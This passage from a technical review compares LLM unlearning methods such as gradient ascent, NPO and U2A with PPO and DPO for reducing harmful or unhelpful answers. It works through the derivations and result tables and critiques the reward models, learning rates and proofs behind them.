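Feng and colleagues also use a membership inference attack to test whether the models have forgotten the data. The attack uses a text's least likely tokens to predict whether the model was trained on it. On UltraFeedback every score, including the retrained model's, lies between 0.519 and 0.526, where 0.5 is chance, so the attack is too weak here to separate the methods.

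### When unlearning a bad answer does harm

A short calculation shows why unlearning a bad answer can make a model worse. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward of the model's answers, and let $\ell(\theta)$ be the unlearning loss on one bad answer. For gradient ascent, $\ell=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Suppose that unlearning minimises

$$\omega\,\ell(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

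where $\theta_0$ are the parameters before unlearning and $\omega$ is the weight on the example. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\omega\nabla\ell+2\lambda(\theta-\theta_0)=0$, and the parameters have moved by

$$\theta-\theta_0=-\frac{\omega}{2\lambda}\nabla\ell$$

Strictly, this gradient belongs to the new parameters, but for a small weight it is close to the gradient at $\theta_0$. The change in reward is approximately the dot product of $\nabla J$ and this movement. With $\lambda=1$, that gives the estimate Feng and colleagues use:

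$$\Delta J\approx-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J\cdot\nabla\ell$$

The vector $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that makes the bad answer more likely. Unlearning the answer therefore helps if a step in that direction would lower the average reward, and hurts if the step would raise it.

In a model with only two parameters and $\nabla J=(2,\,1)$, suppose bad answer A has the gradient $(-1,\,0.5)$. Its dot product with $\nabla J$ is −1.5, and unlearning A with a weight of 0.1 raises the reward by 0.075. Bad answer B has the gradient $(0.5,\,1)$ and a dot product of 2, so unlearning it with the same weight lowers the reward by 0.1. Unlearning both lowers the reward slightly, so it is better to unlearn only A.

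Answer B could be a harmful answer written in clear, well-organised prose. Making it less likely would also make the model's harmless answers less clear, which could lower the reward by more than removing the harm raises it.

Feng and colleagues checked whether such cases occur in practice. A single example hardly changes a large model, so they drew 150 random groups of 32 bad answers and trained Llama 2 to unlearn each group separately. Some groups raised the alignment score and others lowered it, by widely varying amounts. Measurement noise alone would make some groups appear to lower the score, but the results also followed a pattern.

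Feng and colleagues scored individual tokens with a reward model and called a token "low-reward" if it scored below the dataset's average. On SafeRLHF, unlearning a group mostly improved alignment if more than 60% of its tokens were low-reward, and mostly worsened it below that threshold. The threshold was 57.5% on UltraFeedback and on HaluEval, a dataset of answers with invented facts. They conclude that unlearning a bad answer worsens alignment if too much of its text is good.

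This explanation is plausible, since the losses also lower the probability of an answer's harmless tokens. The evidence on harmfulness, however, depends on an awkward choice of reward model. The researchers scored the tokens with Beaver-7B-v3.0 because it gives a value for each token. The model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, describes it as a preference model for making an assistant more helpful. A detailed, competent answer to a dangerous question may score well on helpfulness. If the "high-reward" text includes such answers, unlearning that text could lower a helpfulness score while making the model safer.

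### How U2A chooses and weights examples

U2A gives each bad answer $i$ a weight $\omega_i$. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and an answer with a weight of zero plays no part in unlearning. The method looks for the weights that minimise

$$g(\omega)=-J\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big)+\kappa\sum_i\sqrt{\omega_i}$$

where $\theta^*(\omega)$ are the parameters that result from unlearning with those weights:

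$$\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\;\sum_i\omega_i\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda L_R(\theta)$$

Here $L_R$ is the protective term. The problem is bi-level, meaning that an inner optimisation does the unlearning and an outer one evaluates the unlearned model by its reward. The constant $\kappa$ is 0.5 in the experiments. The sum of square roots favours short lists of examples. It is 1 if a single answer has all the weight, 2 if four answers share it equally, and about 32 if a thousand do.

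Trying every set of weights would take far too long, so U2A builds up the list in rounds:

1. It scores each bad answer by its estimated marginal gain, which is how much the outer objective would improve if the answer's weight rose slightly.
2. It takes the highest-scoring answers as a starting set and gives them equal weights. On SafeRLHF the starting set has 1,536 answers for Llama 2 and 1,024 for Llama 3. On UltraFeedback it has 1,024 and 2,048.
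3. It trains the model on the weighted unlearning loss.
4. It adds the best-scoring answers from those not yet in the set.
5. It holds the model fixed and adjusts the weights.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until a round improves the objective by no more than 0.01, or until it reaches the limit of ten rounds.

The marginal gain of answer $k$ is

$$-\nabla J^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k-\frac{\kappa}{2\sqrt{\omega_k}}$$

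The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the inner objective. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, so Feng and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. The first part then reduces to $-\nabla J\cdot\nabla\ell_k$, the same dot product as in the two-parameter example.

The second part is infinite for an answer that has no weight yet, so the formula can't be used as written for new candidates. This matters little in practice, because the term would be the same for every unselected answer and would not change their order. After both simplifications, U2A ranks bad answers by how directly their gradients oppose the gradient of the reward.

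To adjust the weights in step 5, the method multiplies each one by an exponential factor and rescales them to add up to one:

$$\omega_i\leftarrow\frac{\omega_i\,e^{-\eta\nabla_i g}}{\sum_j\omega_j\,e^{-\eta\nabla_j g}}$$

If $\eta=0.1$ and answers A and B from the example each start with a weight of 0.5, one update gives A about 0.59 and B about 0.41. Further updates widen the gap. The square-root penalty speeds this up because its slope is steepest for small weights, which drives them towards zero.

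At the first step, the three losses push the model in the same direction on the forget set, so they should start with the same set if the reward signal is the same. Later differences come mainly from how each loss trains the model on that set.

Other researchers choose their forget sets by different criteria. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (2025) traces a model's unsatisfactory responses back to the training data that led to them, and unlearns that data. In *Alignment-aware Data Selection for Unlearning in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues work with models that match images to text. They too find that the outcome of unlearning depends largely on what is in the forget set, and they select samples by how well each aligns with the retain set and with the forget set as a whole.

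### Results with selection

On SafeRLHF, selection and weighting made a large difference for gradient ascent and GradDiff:

| Training | Llama 2: reward | Llama 2: ASR-Keyword | Llama 2: ASR-Answer | Llama 3: reward | Llama 3: ASR-Keyword | Llama 3: ASR-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −20.4 | 93% | 84% | −19.8 | 97% | 85% |
| Retrained | −18.2 | 87% | 60% | −17.9 | 96% | 74% |
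| Gradient ascent + U2A | −16.0 | 75% | 11% | −7.6 | 25% | 16% |
| GradDiff + U2A | −15.8 | 64% | 9% | −12.6 | 42% | 10% |
| NPO + U2A | −19.6 | 95% | 83% | −13.8 | 78% | 70% |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or GradDiff, both models answer only 9% to 16% of harmful requests. When Llama 2 is trained with gradient ascent and U2A, 75% of its replies contain none of the listed refusal phrases, but only 11% count as answers to the request. At least 63% of its replies therefore neither comply nor contain a listed refusal phrase. They could be refusals in other words, changes of subject or nonsense. On Llama 3 the two percentages are much closer, so most of its harmless replies contain a refusal phrase.

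NPO barely worked on Llama 2. ASR-Answer fell by less than one point, and slightly fewer replies contained a refusal phrase than before unlearning. A likely cause is that NPO's weight on long answers fades. NPO did better on Llama 3, where Feng and colleagues used nearly twice the learning rate, but the model still complied with 70% of the requests.

The results on UltraFeedback, before and after adding U2A to each loss, are:

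| Model and loss | Reward | Win rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, gradient ascent | −8.3 → −7.2 | 11.7% → 20.1% | 3.5 → 2.6 |
| Llama 2, GradDiff | −8.0 → −7.2 | 14.5% → 18.4% | 3.8 → 2.6 |
| Llama 2, NPO | −8.2 → −8.0 | 13.5% → 14.4% | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | −4.8 → 1.1 | 13.1% → 24.8% | 2.8 → 9.4 |
| Llama 3, GradDiff | −2.3 → 1.2 | 17.9% → 24.2% | 3.0 → 9.3 |
| Llama 3, NPO | −4.6 → −0.2 | 12.6% → 20.6% | 2.7 → 10.1 |

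Every reward and win rate improved, though NPO again gained little on Llama 2. GradDiff lost its clear lead on Llama 3 because gradient ascent gained more from the selection than GradDiff did.

On Llama 3, perplexity more than tripled with all three losses and ended well above its pre-unlearning value of 3.9. The text may be less fluent or only more varied. The win rates make a collapse into gibberish unlikely, since a judge would be unlikely to prefer gibberish twice as often. On Llama 2, perplexity fell or stayed level, but replies after gradient ascent and GradDiff were slightly less similar in meaning to their prompts once U2A was added.

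NPO is not always the weakest of the three losses. The earlier version of the study also included an experiment on reducing invented facts in Llama 2's answers on HaluEval. With U2A, NPO lowered the hallucination score from 65 to 48, while gradient ascent and GradDiff lowered it to about 50.

### More than deletion

Deleting what a model learned from the bad answers should bring it to about the retrained model's score. On SafeRLHF, gradient ascent with U2A raised Llama 3's reward by 12.2 points, whereas retraining raised it by 1.9. Most of the improvement therefore cannot come from deletion. U2A uses the bad answers as a source of possible changes to the model, and keeps the changes that raise the reward.

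That is a legitimate way to align a model, and arguably more useful than deletion. But it makes U2A closer to reinforcement learning than its name suggests, and its results depend on the quality of the reward signal.

Feng and colleagues use two reward models, Beaver for the tokens and Skywork for the final results. One of these supplies $J$, and both learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Beaver learned from PKU-SafeRLHF itself. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 81,973 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Another reward model labelled 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 10% and people 17%. The set includes 6,709 pairs from a safety dataset in which the chosen answer refuses a harmful prompt or complies with a harmless one.

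A developer who runs U2A doesn't have to supply good answers, but the method still depends on them, because the reward model that influences the choice of examples was trained on tens of thousands of them, including refusals. There can still be a practical saving, since both reward models are public and free to reuse. The saving would be much smaller for a developer whose idea of good behaviour differs from the one in the public data, because they would first have to collect new comparisons.

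If the Skywork model guides the selection, the evaluation may also be circular, because U2A optimises the score that later measures its success. Win rates and attack success rates are therefore better evidence, and in the final version of the study they improved along with the reward in most cases.

### The convexity assumption

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some change in the weights improves alignment without making unlearning worse. The proof assumes that the unlearning loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl. Adding the protective term then guarantees that $H$ has an inverse.

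The gradient ascent loss does not fit this assumption even in the simplest case. Take a linear classifier with two labels and parameters $\theta$, which gives the unwanted label the probability $p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. The ordinary prediction loss $-\log p$ is convex, so the unlearning loss $\log p$ curves the other way. With the parameter penalty added, the curvature in the direction of $x$ is

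$$2\lambda-\omega\,p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

At $\lambda=1$, $\omega=1$ and $p=0.5$, this is positive only if $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is below 8. A strong enough penalty can therefore make the result hold, but the assumption in the proof is not enough to do so. In a deep network, the curvature varies with the parameters and can have either sign.

The error affects the guarantee more than the algorithm, which replaces $H$ with the identity matrix anyway. The theorem also concerns only a small change in the weights, so it cannot explain a gain of 12 points.

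### Learning rates and the random control

The learning rates may make the comparison between weighted and unweighted runs unfair. Feng and colleagues list twelve, one for each combination of loss, model and dataset, ranging from $4.25\times10^{-5}$ to $1.9\times10^{-4}$. The entries have labels such as "GA & U2A", which the results tables also use for the weighted runs. The settings of the unweighted methods "strictly" follow their original papers, most of which dealt with other tasks. If the listed rates apply only to the weighted runs, then only those runs had learning rates adjusted to the data, and part of U2A's advantage could come from better-chosen rates. The labels could also mean that each rate applies to both the plain loss and its weighted version, which would make the comparison fair.

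The earlier version helps a little, because it used a single learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ and the same settings with and without U2A. These are its results on SafeRLHF, with rewards from the Beaver model:

| Model and loss | Reward | ASR-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, gradient ascent | −4.6 → 1.5 | 57% → 53% |
| Llama 2, GradDiff | −4.8 → 2.6 | 58% → 57% |
| Llama 2, NPO | −6.0 → −3.7 | 54% → 53% |
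| Llama 3, gradient ascent | −2.6 → 0.0 | 75% → 71% |
| Llama 3, GradDiff | −1.9 → 1.0 | 64% → 62% |
| Llama 3, NPO | −3.8 → −0.2 | 92% → 90% |

Selecting the examples raised the reward by two to seven points under equal settings, so tuning alone does not explain U2A's effect on reward. ASR-Answer fell by less than four points in every case, so a higher score from a model that rewards helpfulness evidently did not mean many fewer harmful answers.

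The sharp falls in harmful answers appear only in the final version, where the learning rates on SafeRLHF are 10 to 30 times higher. The data split and the algorithm's settings also changed, so we cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate by comparing the two sets of results. The higher learning rates, rather than a better choice of examples, may have produced much of the improvement in safety.

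The best evidence for choosing examples by marginal gain is an ablation in which Feng and colleagues compared unlearning the highest-gain examples with unlearning randomly chosen ones. The high-gain examples consistently gave better alignment. Adding too many low-gain examples didn't improve alignment further, and in some cases reversed part of the earlier improvement.

If both arms used the same training settings, a difference in learning rates would not explain this result. The result also agrees with the two-parameter example, in which adding answer B cancels the benefit of unlearning answer A. The random control does not show whether the model is safer or only scores better on the reward model. Testing that would require comparing the share of harmful requests that models trained on each selection still answer, with the unweighted losses tuned as carefully as the weighted ones.

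## Comparison with PPO and DPO

PPO and DPO also make bad answers less likely. Yao and colleagues argue that RLHF does this only indirectly, because it needs many rounds of good and bad samples before harmful tokens become less likely than helpful ones. This argument doesn't apply well to DPO, whose loss includes a term that lowers the probability of bad answers in nearly the same way as gradient ascent. The larger difference is that DPO also trains the model towards a preferred answer, and PPO trains it towards whichever sampled answers scored well.

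### One step with a preferred answer

In the four-answer example, let harmful answer A be the rejected answer and the refusal the preferred one. With $\beta=1$ and a step size of 1, the first DPO step combines half a step of gradient ascent on A with half a step of ordinary training on the refusal:

| Part of the step | Harmful A | Harmful B | Refusal | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on A, halved | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.075 | +0.025 |
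| Ordinary training on the refusal, halved | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.425 | −0.025 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |

A's logit falls by as much as it does under a full step of gradient ascent, but B's logit no longer rises. The probabilities compare as follows:

| Training | Harmful A | Harmful B | Refusal | Gibberish | Either harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
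| Gradient ascent, 1 step | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| DPO, 1 step | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 steps | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| DPO, 5 steps | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

After five steps of DPO, the refusal is the most likely answer. B is still about as likely as it was at the start, because it appears in no preference pair.

PPO can lower B without a dataset that contains it, because it trains on answers the model generates. If a reward model gives the refusal a score of 1 and the other three answers 0, the average score is 0.15. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the average update to each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. That gives −0.075 for A, −0.045 for B, +0.128 for the refusal and −0.008 for gibberish. However, PPO can only reinforce answers the model already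 produces. If the refusal had started with a probability of 0.001, its logit would rise by only about 0.001 per step, whereas the first DPO step would still raise it by 0.50.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make the preferred answer in its training data less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it falls even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the preferred answer's probability **likelihood displacement** in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same word with a space in front, but "catastrophic" if it moves to much worse ones.

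The four-answer example cannot show this effect because each answer has its own logit. In a real model, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, and the logit of a token $z$ is the dot product $W_z\cdot h$, where $W_z$ is a list of numbers belonging to that token. If the token vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, from the rejected token towards the preferred one. The logit of any token $z$ then changes in proportion to

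$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big)$$

Suppose each token has a single number for agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by $-1-(-2)=+1$. The logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, they end at about 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49. The loss has fallen because the probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

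Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

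They then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and DPO trained the model to make one of them less likely. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on the test prompts.

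The cause, in their analysis, is that the two answers in a pair are too similar from the model's point of view. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\Big(\sum_k h_k^{w}\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h_k^{l}\Big)-\Big\lVert\sum_k h_k^{w}\Big\rVert^2$$

where $h_k^{w}$ and $h_k^{l}$ are the hidden states at position $k$ of the preferred and the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced more displacement, and in the subsets with the lowest scores the preferred answers became more likely, as intended. Counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict displacement.

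For the refusal task, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on this small set raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

Gradient ascent and NPO avoid one cause of this failure, pairs of two refusals, because a forget set of harmful answers contains no refusals to make less likely. But refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer can therefore make refusals rarer, although in that experiment DPO also trained the model towards another answer that complied.

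DPO also needs its preferred answers to be good. Duan and colleagues found that DPO did much worse on most measures with the original pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF than when they kept the human-labelled bad answers but replaced the preferred answers with ones written by the model. Fine-tuning on safe answers alone made the model only somewhat less harmful and severely lowered its MMLU score.

### The role of bad answers during training

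Since PPO and DPO combine two pushes, their final results don't reveal how much the bad answers contributed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two with a method they call endpoint probing. They collect the finished model's answers to held-out prompts and call these the endpoints. Then they go back to earlier checkpoints and compute

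$$\delta=\nabla L_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla L$$

where $L_{\text{end}}$ is the prediction loss on the endpoints and $L$ is the training loss. If $\delta$ is positive, a small training step at that checkpoint makes the endpoints more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. Gradients add up, so the score also splits into one part for the answers that training makes more likely and another for those it makes less likely.

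The paper tests NPO without a retain loss on TOFU, using Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The score was positive throughout, and the paper interprets this as evidence that training on bad answers alone still moves the model towards a stable target. However, a positive average is partly built into the method, because the NPO steps themselves produced the endpoints. A stable target can also be a bad one, as in the four-answer example, where gradient ascent moves steadily towards harmful answer B.

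For DPO, the result depended on the prompts. In Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its endpoints on held-out prompts from the same dataset, while the rejected answers had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the preferred answers moved the model towards the endpoints early in training and the rejected answers moved it away, but these effects later reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

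A part of the loss can be useful even when its score is negative. When Wang and colleagues removed the rejected answers early in training, or the preferred answers late, the model's win rate fell. They conclude that the part with the negative score restrains the other part.

A version of DPO that gradually shifts the weight from the preferred answers to the rejected ones had higher win rates than standard DPO on all the models tested. This result slightly conflicts with the finding that dropping the preferred answers late does harm, though a gradual shift is a milder change than a sudden removal.

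GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Under both algorithms, answers with above-average scores moved the model towards its endpoints throughout training, and those with below-average scores steadily moved it away. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives, but they note that it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether it finds better ones.

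The role of a bad answer therefore depends on the rest of the loss. In DPO, rejected answers helped with unfamiliar prompts mainly after the preferred answers had already changed the model. A developer with only bad answers has no preferred answers to produce that initial change, so results from DPO may not apply to unlearning. The DPO and PPO experiments also concerned helpfulness rather than the removal of harmful behaviour.

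### Harmlessness

Two studies directly compare the unlearning losses with PPO or DPO on harmful prompts. Yao and colleagues used one model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues used two, with 7 and 8 billion. Both studies took their harmlessness training data from PKU-SafeRLHF. None of the comparisons includes error bars, so small differences mean little. The results also may not carry over to much larger models.

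Yao and colleagues ran the full RLHF pipeline on OPT-1.3B with mostly default settings. The table shows results on 200 unseen harmful prompts, and then the reward score for answers to ordinary questions. All three unlearning runs include the KL term that protects ordinary answers.

| Training | Harmful rate | Diversity | Reward on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
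| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF with PPO | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent + KL + mismatched answers | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent + KL + fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

*Large Language Model Unlearning* concludes that unlearning achieves better alignment than RLHF without training on any examples of good answers. Gradient ascent did give fewer harmful answers, 6 out of 200 compared with 15 for RLHF. But its replies mostly repeat a single character, whereas RLHF produced the most varied text of all the methods compared and scored better than gradient ascent on ordinary questions.

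The run with mismatched answers is a fairer comparison with RLHF because its replies are varied, and it gave 14 harmful answers, about as many as RLHF. The run with a fixed refusal had the lowest harmful rate, varied text and about the same reward as RLHF. It is the strongest evidence for unlearning in this comparison, but the fixed refusal is itself a good answer. Yao and colleagues tuned the loss weights for their own method, which may have given it an advantage over an RLHF run with default settings.

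Feng and colleagues compare PPO and DPO with U2A, which selects and weights the bad answers. All the unlearning results here and in the next two subsections use U2A. The test on SafeRLHF gave these results:

| Training | Llama 2: reward | Llama 2: ASR-Keyword | Llama 2: ASR-Answer | Llama 3: reward | Llama 3: ASR-Keyword | Llama 3: ASR-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −8.2 | 9% | 0% | −8.6 | 34% | 3% |
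| DPO | −8.1 | 17% | 0% | −7.2 | 14% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent + U2A | −16.0 | 75% | 11% | −7.6 | 25% | 16% |
| GradDiff + U2A | −15.8 | 64% | 9% | −12.6 | 42% | 10% |
| NPO + U2A | −19.6 | 95% | 83% | −13.8 | 78% | 70% |

On Llama 2, PPO and DPO are far ahead. The model's reward before unlearning was −20.4, so gradient ascent achieved only about a third of DPO's improvement. On Llama 3, gradient ascent has a lower reward than DPO but a higher one than PPO, even though the model still answers 16% of the harmful requests after gradient ascent, compared with 3% after PPO. ASR-Answer is the more direct measure of harmlessness, and by that measure PPO and DPO beat every unlearning loss on both models.

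ASR-Keyword helps show what the models do when they don't answer. After DPO on Llama 2, 83% of replies contain one of the listed refusal phrases, so the model mostly refuses. After gradient ascent, only 25% do. The lack of a listed phrase alone does not prove that a reply is bad, since after PPO on Llama 3, 34% of replies also lack one but only 3% answer the request.

The reward scores suggest that many of Llama 2's replies are not good refusals. The reward model learned partly from pairs in which the better answer refuses a harmful prompt, so it should score a clear refusal well. If the 11% of replies that comply scored about −20, like the model's average before unlearning, and the rest scored as well as DPO's, the average would be about −9.5. The actual average is −16, so the replies that don't comply must score much worse than DPO's.

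After gradient ascent, 75% of Llama 3's replies contain a refusal phrase, more than after PPO. Unlearning seems to have brought back refusals from Meta's safety training. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama 3's larger pre-training, which would help it infer good behaviour from bad examples. But they also used a learning rate nearly twice as high for gradient ascent on Llama 3, so the difference may not be entirely due to the model.

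The methods used different data and possibly different starting points. Feng and colleagues set aside 2,000 examples for testing and a fifth of the remaining pairs for PPO and DPO. They used the other four fifths to train PPO's reward model or to build the mixture of good and bad answers for the unlearning experiments. They do not make clear whether PPO and DPO also started from a model trained on that mixture. If PPO and DPO started from Meta's original chat models, part of their success is due to Meta's safety training.

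The unlearning step used only bad answers, but the models had already trained on preferred answers in the mixtures. PPO and DPO trained on 2,407 pairs from SafeRLHF and 12,227 from UltraFeedback. Based on the shares of good and bad answers that Feng and colleagues give, the corresponding mixtures contained roughly 3,400 and 14,700 preferred answers, more than DPO used in each case. The experiment therefore does not show how well unlearning works on a model that has not trained on preferred answers.

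### Helpfulness

Unlearning does better on UltraFeedback, where a bad answer is one that lost a comparison. Feng and colleagues also tested a third model, Qwen2.5-14B, on this dataset. The win rates are length-controlled.

| Training | Llama 2: reward | Llama 2: win rate | Llama 3: reward | Llama 3: win rate | Qwen: reward | Qwen: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −8.6 | 11.9% | −5.0 | 10.6% | −5.3 | 8.0% |
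| PPO | −7.0 | 17.1% | −1.3 | 23.4% | −2.9 | 14.7% |
| DPO | −6.7 | 16.6% | −0.3 | 25.3% | −2.8 | 14.5% |
| Gradient ascent + U2A | −7.2 | 20.1% | 1.1 | 24.8% | −2.3 | 15.0% |
| GradDiff + U2A | −7.2 | 18.4% | 1.2 | 24.2% | −2.9 | 11.2% |
| NPO + U2A | −8.0 | 14.4% | −0.2 | 20.6% | −4.1 | 10.6% |

Gradient ascent with U2A performs about as well as PPO and DPO. On Llama 2 it has a lower reward than DPO but a clearly higher win rate, while on Llama 3 it has a higher reward but a lower win rate. GradDiff performs about as well as PPO and DPO on the two Llama models but worse on Qwen. NPO has a lower win rate than PPO and DPO on all three models.

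Some of these comparisons are too close to call, because the study gives different values for the same result in different tables:

| Result | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on Llama 3, length-controlled win rate | 25.30% | 29.30% |
| Gradient ascent on Qwen, length-controlled win rate | 14.97% | 13.97% |
| Gradient ascent on Llama 2, win rate against GPT-4 | 10.83% | 10.63% |
| GradDiff on Llama 3, ASR-Summary on SafeRLHF | 17.3% | 7.8% |

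These look like typing errors, but some affect the comparison with DPO. Depending on which figures are correct, DPO leads gradient ascent on Llama 3 by either half a point or 4.5 points, and gradient ascent on Qwen scores either better or worse than DPO's 14.46%. The claim that unlearning matches DPO on helpfulness holds for Llama 3 only if the lower DPO figure is correct.

Feng and colleagues explain the cases in which U2A does not win by its lack of good examples, and they write that a model must also learn "what to generate". To test this, they added preferred answers to the training, measured as a percentage of the number that PPO and DPO use. The length-controlled win rates were:

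| Model and loss | None | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 24.8% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3, GradDiff | 24.2% | 27.6% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3, NPO | 20.6% | 21.1% | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 14.0% | 14.3% | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen, GradDiff | 11.2% | 11.5% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen, NPO | 10.6% | 11.1% | 11.5% | 12.2% |

Preferred answers improved the results with every loss on both models. For gradient ascent on Llama 3, the first 20% produced about two thirds of the total improvement, and going from 40% to 60% added little for any loss on either model. A developer who can obtain a few thousand good answers should probably use them.

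With 40% of the preferred answers, gradient ascent and GradDiff on Llama 3 beat the higher of the two DPO figures. On Qwen, only gradient ascent beat DPO and PPO, by less than a point. NPO stayed below DPO on both models. Feng and colleagues write that U2A outperforms PPO and DPO when it has the same proportion of good examples, but they report results only up to 60%.

### Running time

Yao and colleagues found that unlearning took about 2% as long as the full RLHF pipeline on the same GPU. A large gap is plausible because RLHF has three stages, but the unlearning run was also very short, at 1,000 batches of two examples. Some of the time saved may come from using less data.

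Feng and colleagues write that U2A is significantly more efficient than both PPO and DPO, but their measurements support this only for PPO. The table gives the minutes for one pass over the training data. The "DPO, scaled" column is their estimate of how long DPO would take with as many examples as U2A used.

| Dataset and model | PPO with reward model training | PPO alone | DPO | DPO, scaled | Gradient ascent + U2A |
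|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, Llama 2 | 172 | 98 | 17 | 29 | 27 |
| SafeRLHF, Llama 3 | 186 | 112 | 18 | 31 | 18 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 2 | 1,068 | 236 | 132 | 295 | 221 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 | 1,136 | 304 | 156 | 349 | 270 |

DPO was faster than gradient ascent in three of the four cases and equally fast in the other. It was slower only after scaling, which counts a preference pair as one example even though it contains two answers. The 2,407 pairs from SafeRLHF contain 4,814 answers, more than the 4,069 that U2A used. DPO took less time per answer in all four cases.

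The time advantage over PPO also depends on whether reward model training is counted. Most of PPO's time on UltraFeedback went into training the reward model. U2A needs a reward signal too, but Feng and colleagues used public reward models and did not count the time taken to train them. With a ready-made reward model, PPO would take only 7% longer than gradient ascent on UltraFeedback with Llama 2 and 13% longer with Llama 3, though on fewer than half as many examples. On SafeRLHF, PPO alone still took about four to six times as long.

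These figures cover a single pass, but U2A can repeat its cycle of training, selection and reweighting up to ten times. It also needs a gradient for every candidate answer to estimate the marginal gains. Plain gradient ascent on the whole forget set, without selection, requires neither the repeated cycles nor these estimates, but Llama 3 still answered 83% of the harmful requests after it.

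## Side effects on refusals, helpfulness and other behaviour

When a user asks how to ruin a neighbour's lawn, an unlearned model can avoid giving a harmful answer by returning blank space, printing random text, saying that the sky is blue, or declining to help. A classifier that checks only for harm accepts all four replies, but Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, accept only the refusal.

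### What should count as success

Yao and colleagues accept any harmless output when money and computing power are short, assuming the developer has no other model to write good answers. They also prefer no answer to a wrong one. They criticise an earlier method of making a model forget *Harry Potter* because the model may then describe Harry as an actor, writer or director.

*BLADE* (2026) defends nonsense output on similar grounds. A plausible wrong answer can mislead people, whereas a string of symbols is obviously not an answer. A filter like the one Yao and colleagues used can replace nonsense with a refusal, but a fluent, off-topic reply would be much harder to catch. The assumption that no other model can help has also become less realistic, since free chat models can now write refusals on demand.

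Zhao and colleagues call the usual tests "impractical and biased". They consider the tests impractical because blank or irrelevant replies frustrate users and are irresponsible in an assistant that should be honest. They consider them biased because the tests ignore refusals of harmless requests and measure general ability only by perplexity on the retain set. The criticism about perplexity is slightly unfair to Yao and colleagues, who also scored ordinary answers with a reward model, though only on questions from the same dataset as their normal training data.

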